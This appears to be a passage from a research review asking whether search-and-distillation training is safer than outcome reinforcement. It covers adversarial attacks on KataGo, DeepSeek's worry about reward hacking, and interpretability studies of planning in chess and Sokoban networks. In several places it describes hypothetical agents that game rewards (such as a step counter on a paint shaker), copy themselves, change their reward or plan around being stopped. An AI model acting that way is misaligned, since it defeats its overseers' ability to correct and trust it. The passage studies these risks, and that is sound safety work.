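| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
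| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack and the separately trained ring attacks worked less well against deeper search, but three of the ring attacks still won between 42% and 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

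Each defense worked well against the attacks used to train it. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but still lost to new versions of the ring that a human would find no harder to handle than the old ones. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

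The transformer's losses show that convolutional networks were not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because neither side exploits a mistake that both make. This explanation would also apply to systems trained without search and distillation. In earlier work by Gleave and others, adversaries beat simulated humanoid fighters that had learned through self-play with a policy gradient method.

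These results are a concrete case of optimizing a learned estimate of winning, as Turner described. They show that KataGo plays badly in one kind of position, but nothing suggests that it acquired a goal other than winning.

### Tree search in language models

Language models have proved harder to combine with tree search. DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style loop while developing its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team divided answers into smaller parts and explored them using Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model, then trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting questions and answers.

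The number of possible texts made search difficult. If ten next tokens are plausible at every point, a passage of 172 tokens has as many possible versions as Go has positions, about 10¹⁷². The team limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, where no nearby change looks better. The value model that guided every step was also difficult to train, so the language model could not keep improving through its own search. Search did help at run time when the team used a value model that was already trained.

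DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which score each step of an answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also said that a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it complicates the process. For similar reasons, the team trained its first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

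DeepSeek therefore chose direct outcome reinforcement partly to avoid a learned evaluator that the model could exploit. We would expect the opposite if search and distillation were always the milder option. But "inevitably" is the developers' judgment, and they reported no experiment comparing how much hacking each method produced. Fixed rules can fail too, since they may reward a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

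Training for the final R1 model also included some selection and distillation. In one of the four training stages, the team sampled many solutions, kept correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. But it abandoned the fine-grained tree search and the step-by-step evaluator.

Later work suggests that the size of the tree can be managed. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses MCTS while training a language model on problems with checkable answers. It treats 256 tokens as one step, so a response of 16,384 tokens has at most 64 steps. Among the step lengths tested, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance. Longer steps left fewer branches to explore and made correct solutions harder to find. DeepSeek's failure may therefore be due more to its particular setup than to tree search in general.

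### AlphaProof and formal ground truth

Formal mathematics has a more reliable evaluator. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in a 2025 paper, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step, and learns from the proofs it finds. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

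Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, compares proof checkers such as Lean to the simulator in AlphaZero. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he writes that the simulator gives perfect information about which positions lead to checkmate, and Lean gives perfect information about which proofs are correct. In both cases, a program can keep generating attempts and learning from the good ones without new human data. He points out that law, military strategy and running a business have no equivalent.

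A proof checker keeps the errors of a learned reward model out of the loop, because an invalid proof cannot earn a high score by looking convincing. But it checks only the formal statement it receives. Suppose someone accidentally asks for a proof that every whole number both greater than 5 and less than 5 is prime. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true, and proving it does not solve the intended problem. A search will find such shortcuts easily, so people still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

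### Whether legal moves make an engine safe

Chess engines are superhuman at chess and harmless, which some people take as evidence that strong search can be safe. A chess engine searches only over legal moves, so it cannot bribe or threaten an opponent. Its model of the world contains only a chessboard, and it has no training data about people or computers.

The record of game engines supports this argument. KataGo's blunders and AlphaZero's contradictory outputs led only to worse play. But the first AlphaGo, which learned partly by policy gradient, had the same limits. These limits show that narrow systems are safer than broad ones, but they are no reason to prefer distillation to direct outcome reinforcement.

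A short list of permitted actions doesn't guarantee the behaviour designers want, either. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy built a program that played Nintendo games by searching over button presses and scoring the results with a measure it had derived from recordings of human play. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. This was harmless only because pausing Tetris affects nothing outside the game.

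A language model also chooses from a fixed list, its vocabulary of tokens. Those tokens can spell out a chess move or a command that deletes a company's files. An engine is safe because of the limits on what its actions can affect, and giving a language model tools removes much of that protection.

Critics of the chess analogy say that a general model trained as hard as possible never to lose at chess could avoid losing by refusing to play. Defenders reply that ordinary chess training would just produce a general model that plays chess well. They are probably right if every training episode is a complete game and the program accepts only legal moves, because refusing would never earn a reward. If the model can use a computer during the game, or can end the episode without playing, training may reinforce other ways to avoid a loss. This would be true of both expert iteration and policy gradients.

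### Byrnes on imitation and continued learning

Another way to avoid these risks would be to build powerful AI entirely by imitating people. Byrnes doubts that such a system would be far more capable than the people it imitated. Human experts keep learning for years, and he thinks imitation captures what they know at a given time much better than how they improve.

Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero. Suppose researchers train it to a rating of 2,500, saving copies along the way, and then train another network on the whole history of those copies. Byrnes is confident that this second network could not continue the improvement to 3,500 without self-play or further changes to its weights. It could easily copy AlphaZero at 2,500, but it would lack the process that would have taken AlphaZero further.

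If an imitator must keep learning to improve, whatever drives that learning can also change its behaviour. Byrnes imagines an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then trains to increase its score, it will soon stop being kind to them, and its initial training by imitation would no longer be a reason to trust it.

Gwern replies that a language model could carry out an AlphaZero-style search in its own text, with no separate search program. It could write down a Go position, imagine 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, and use the results to revise its estimate of the original position. Training on the revised estimate would then improve the model. Byrnes largely agrees that this could work, but says it is just another way of continuing to learn. The updates would still need a source, and they would raise the same questions about where they lead.

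A defender of imitation argues that better methods could copy both what people do and how they learn. The system would then improve as a person does, without a separate objective that might change its values. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate the learning people do over seconds, but not over weeks or months. The record of existing engines cannot settle this disagreement, which is about future methods.

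Search and distillation is a form of the continued learning that Byrnes has in mind. In his account, open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, and a search-and-distillation loop does all three. The network always learns by imitation, but the search it imitates keeps changing under the influence of an evaluator, so we cannot assume that the loop is as safe as imitating a person.

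Byrnes also doubts that the success of game programs will carry over to agents that act in the world. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says that such agents usually judge plans with a learned value function, which becomes unreliable for plans unlike those in training. A bad result can correct the value function afterwards, but the correction may come too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or change its reward function.

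Developers normally deal with unwanted behaviour by stopping the program, changing its reward or training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan around the possibility of being stopped. KataGo was a favourable case. A lost game did no lasting damage and the program did not resist changes, so its developer could add training positions after every discovered attack, but new attacks kept appearing.

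David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton are more optimistic. They propose a reward function that combines real-world measurements according to what a user wants and adapts to the user's feedback. For someone who wants to get fit, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes answers that an agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. User feedback could correct that, because the user would notice and little harm would follow. Feedback would work less well against plans that hide their effects or prevent later correction.

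Byrnes predicts that agents trained mainly on such rewards would be indifferent to people, but he does not say this of current language models, which he thinks take most of their behaviour from human writing. A search-and-distillation loop that starts from a language model would begin with some of that behaviour, but the self-distillation experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that it might not last through many rounds.

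## Studies of planning inside trained networks

A network trained to predict a search's choices might learn to run its own search, with an objective that nobody wrote. Distillation would then produce the kind of system Hubinger and colleagues warned about in 2019. Researchers can't tell from good moves alone whether a network is running a search, so they have looked for planning in the networks' internal computations.

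### When training should favour a learned optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that is an optimizer in their sense. Whether a network qualifies depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it, and a network could likewise play chess well using only a large collection of rules of thumb.

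Their main argument concerns where it pays to do the optimizing. Suppose training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, and the task has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x). Training spreads the rest of its budget over the N situations, so the total for each one is

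(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, the total is 200 − x, so any internal search makes the network worse. With 50 kinds, the total is 20 + 0.8x, which rises from 20 with no internal search to 100 when all of P goes to producing it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, but it gives a reason to expect learned search in varied tasks.

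They name several other conditions that affect whether a network learns to search. One search procedure can be simpler than a separate response for every situation, so a training process biased towards simple networks may favour it. Large networks have more room for such a procedure, and networks that can store intermediate results have more time to run it. A penalty on computing time instead favours answers worked out in advance during training.

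Search and distillation could make a network either less or more likely to learn its own search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a built-in tree search could reduce the benefit of learning another one. But the policy is trained to predict the result of that search, and a network that looked ahead internally might predict it better. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a network that plays chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

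### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, which they ran without any search program. The network was distilled from the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela model, not from its own searches. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and each layer keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what the network stores about one square in one layer.

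They began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. Below, move 1 is the player's move, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the player's next move.

The first test, activation patching, paired each puzzle with a slightly changed version, for example one with an extra piece. The change altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed puzzle. When they did this in layer 10 at the square where move 3 would land, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any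 square not involved in move 1, move 3 or the change to the board averaged only 0.55.

The second test examined attention heads, which move information between squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of move 3 back to the landing square of move 1. Of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, Jenner and colleagues set only the one controlling this link to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking those that would trace the piece's possible moves after move 3 reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer continuations.

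The last experiment used a probe, a small model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe on Leela predicted where move 3 would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves to choose its next one. The tests cover difficult puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as an optimizer must.

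Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to moves 5 and 7. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for move 7 their accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. The effects also depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether successive moves landed on the same square. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that the network represents more than one continuation. However, a tree search would also need the opponent's replies to evaluate a line. Probes could partly recover these replies, but patching showed no significant direct role for them when they landed on squares not shared with other moves in the line.

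Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They approximated each of its components with many simpler parts, most inactive in any one position, and traced which parts raised the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, as we would expect if the network evaluates several moves at once. But separate rules of thumb that each promote a different move could produce the same pattern.

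In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White could checkmate immediately with the queen. The network assigned this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it assigned to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to parts of the network that put too much weight on another pawn's role in defence.

### Correct moves that the last layers override

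Errors of this kind are common in difficult puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) re-examined Jenner and colleagues' network and calculated which move it would choose if the layers after a given one added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

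The look-ahead itself seemed to work in these puzzles. The earlier tests gave similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network played a quiet move, with no capture or check, in 68.3%.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they shifted its internal numbers at a late layer so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The shifted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed but missed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift must do more than restore solutions that later layers had overridden.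 Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, so a general push toward aggressive play would help with many of them.

The override could have come from the training target if the search favored safe moves. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings used in training. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles, so the network had departed from the search it was trained to imitate.

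These positions probably never occurred in training, so the network is most likely applying a habit that works in ordinary games but fails here. The late layers are useful overall. In a tournament between the intermediate policies, the full network scored 2,268 Elo points and the policy from the second-to-last layer scored 1,670. With enough search, the engine also solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search than it would have with the second-to-last layer's policy.

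### Planning in Sokoban agents

Networks can also learn to plan without any search to imitate. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes through a grid onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied agents that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no search program or built-in model of the game's rules. Each agent's network runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. Keeping state is one of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour learned search.

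In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the result. They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations for a single square did far better than probes given only the board. Drawing the predictions as arrows showed paths growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, with longer routes replacing blocked ones. Editing the network's representations of these paths changed what the agent did. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

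In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and used a probe to predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the network so that the probe would read a different direction, the box moved that way in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failed edits called for pushes that would have made the puzzle unsolvable. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked without an obvious dead end.

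The agent also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its internal plan changed 60% faster during these detours. But the researchers could not find an internal estimate of each plan's value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan rather than generating several and choosing the best.

A later analysis of the weights gives a more detailed account. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers found sets of numbers, one for each square of the board, that mark where a box will move in a particular direction. The network builds a plan with them in several steps:

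1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square from both ends.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths from a box compete, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

Clearing the stored values of 37 randomly chosen sets that represent paths reduced the agent's success rate by 41.3%, while clearing those of the 37 sets that do not represent paths reduced it by 10.5%. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 ones.

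Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this agent is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs harmlessly from its reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values along a path don't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers made it take the longer one.

The agent fits the definition only if the path values count as an explicitly represented objective. These values do determine which of several competing paths the agent takes, which a representation of a finished plan would not. It is less clear that ignoring the step cost means the agent has a different goal, because it still tries to put the boxes on the targets, and its preference for short paths comes from how it plans.

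### Whether planning depends on the training method

Leela's network learned by imitating a search, while the Sokoban agents were reinforced directly on outcomes. Both represent future moves and use them to choose the next one, so distillation isn't necessary for internal planning. Jenner and colleagues also cite Brinkmann and colleagues, who found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small network trained to find paths in trees.

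Chess, Sokoban and path-finding have exact rules and endlessly varied positions, and looking ahead gives a large advantage in all three. These shared features are roughly the conditions under which Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search, and they suggest that the task matters more than the training method. Memory between moves does not seem necessary, since Leela's network has none and Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

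The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's move scores is better described as a single round of distillation from a fixed engine than as a network trained without search. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too. Repeating their interventions on Ruoss's transformer could show whether look-ahead requires a teacher from an AlphaZero-style loop.

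None of these studies trained the same network on the same game by both methods. The Sokoban networks differ from Leela's in size, design and task as well as training, so we can't tell whether distillation makes internal planning more or less likely. But the results weaken the case for distillation as a safeguard. Removing the search program from a distilled player would leave what Millidge calls an amortized system, but the network may still do some search internally.

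### Planning and having a goal

A network can plan without having a goal that differs from its training objective. A chess network might represent a line of moves because the line leads to checkmate, or only because the search it imitates would probably play that line. In most positions, these two kinds of network would play the same moves, and the same probes and interventions would work on both.

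A probe can show that a network contains information about a future move, but the network may not use it. An intervention can show that the information affects the choice. Neither method explains why the network selects one plan over another, which a researcher would need to know to identify its goal. Stronger evidence of a goal would come from changing what the network represents as desirable and finding that it plans sensibly for the new outcome in many different situations.

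None of these studies found a distilled network pursuing a different objective from the search it learned from. Sandmann and colleagues came closest, finding that their network departed systematically from the search's choices. But their tests showed that the network looked ahead along the winning line and then had a bias toward safe moves, with no sign of plans whose purpose was safety. The clearest claim of a different objective concerns the Sokoban agent, which learned by direct outcome reinforcement.

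This is weak evidence that distilled networks do not acquire goals of their own, because nobody designed these experiments to reveal such goals. A better test would train a network to imitate a search on tasks where two goals coincide, as they do in the maze with red doors. For instance, the network could train on Sokoban puzzles in which every target is in a corner. Researchers would then give both the network and the original search puzzles with empty corners and targets elsewhere. If the network skilfully pushed boxes into the corners while the search pushed them onto the targets, the network would have learned a goal different from the search's. Training a second copy of the network by policy gradient on the original training puzzles would show whether distillation had made this more or less likely.
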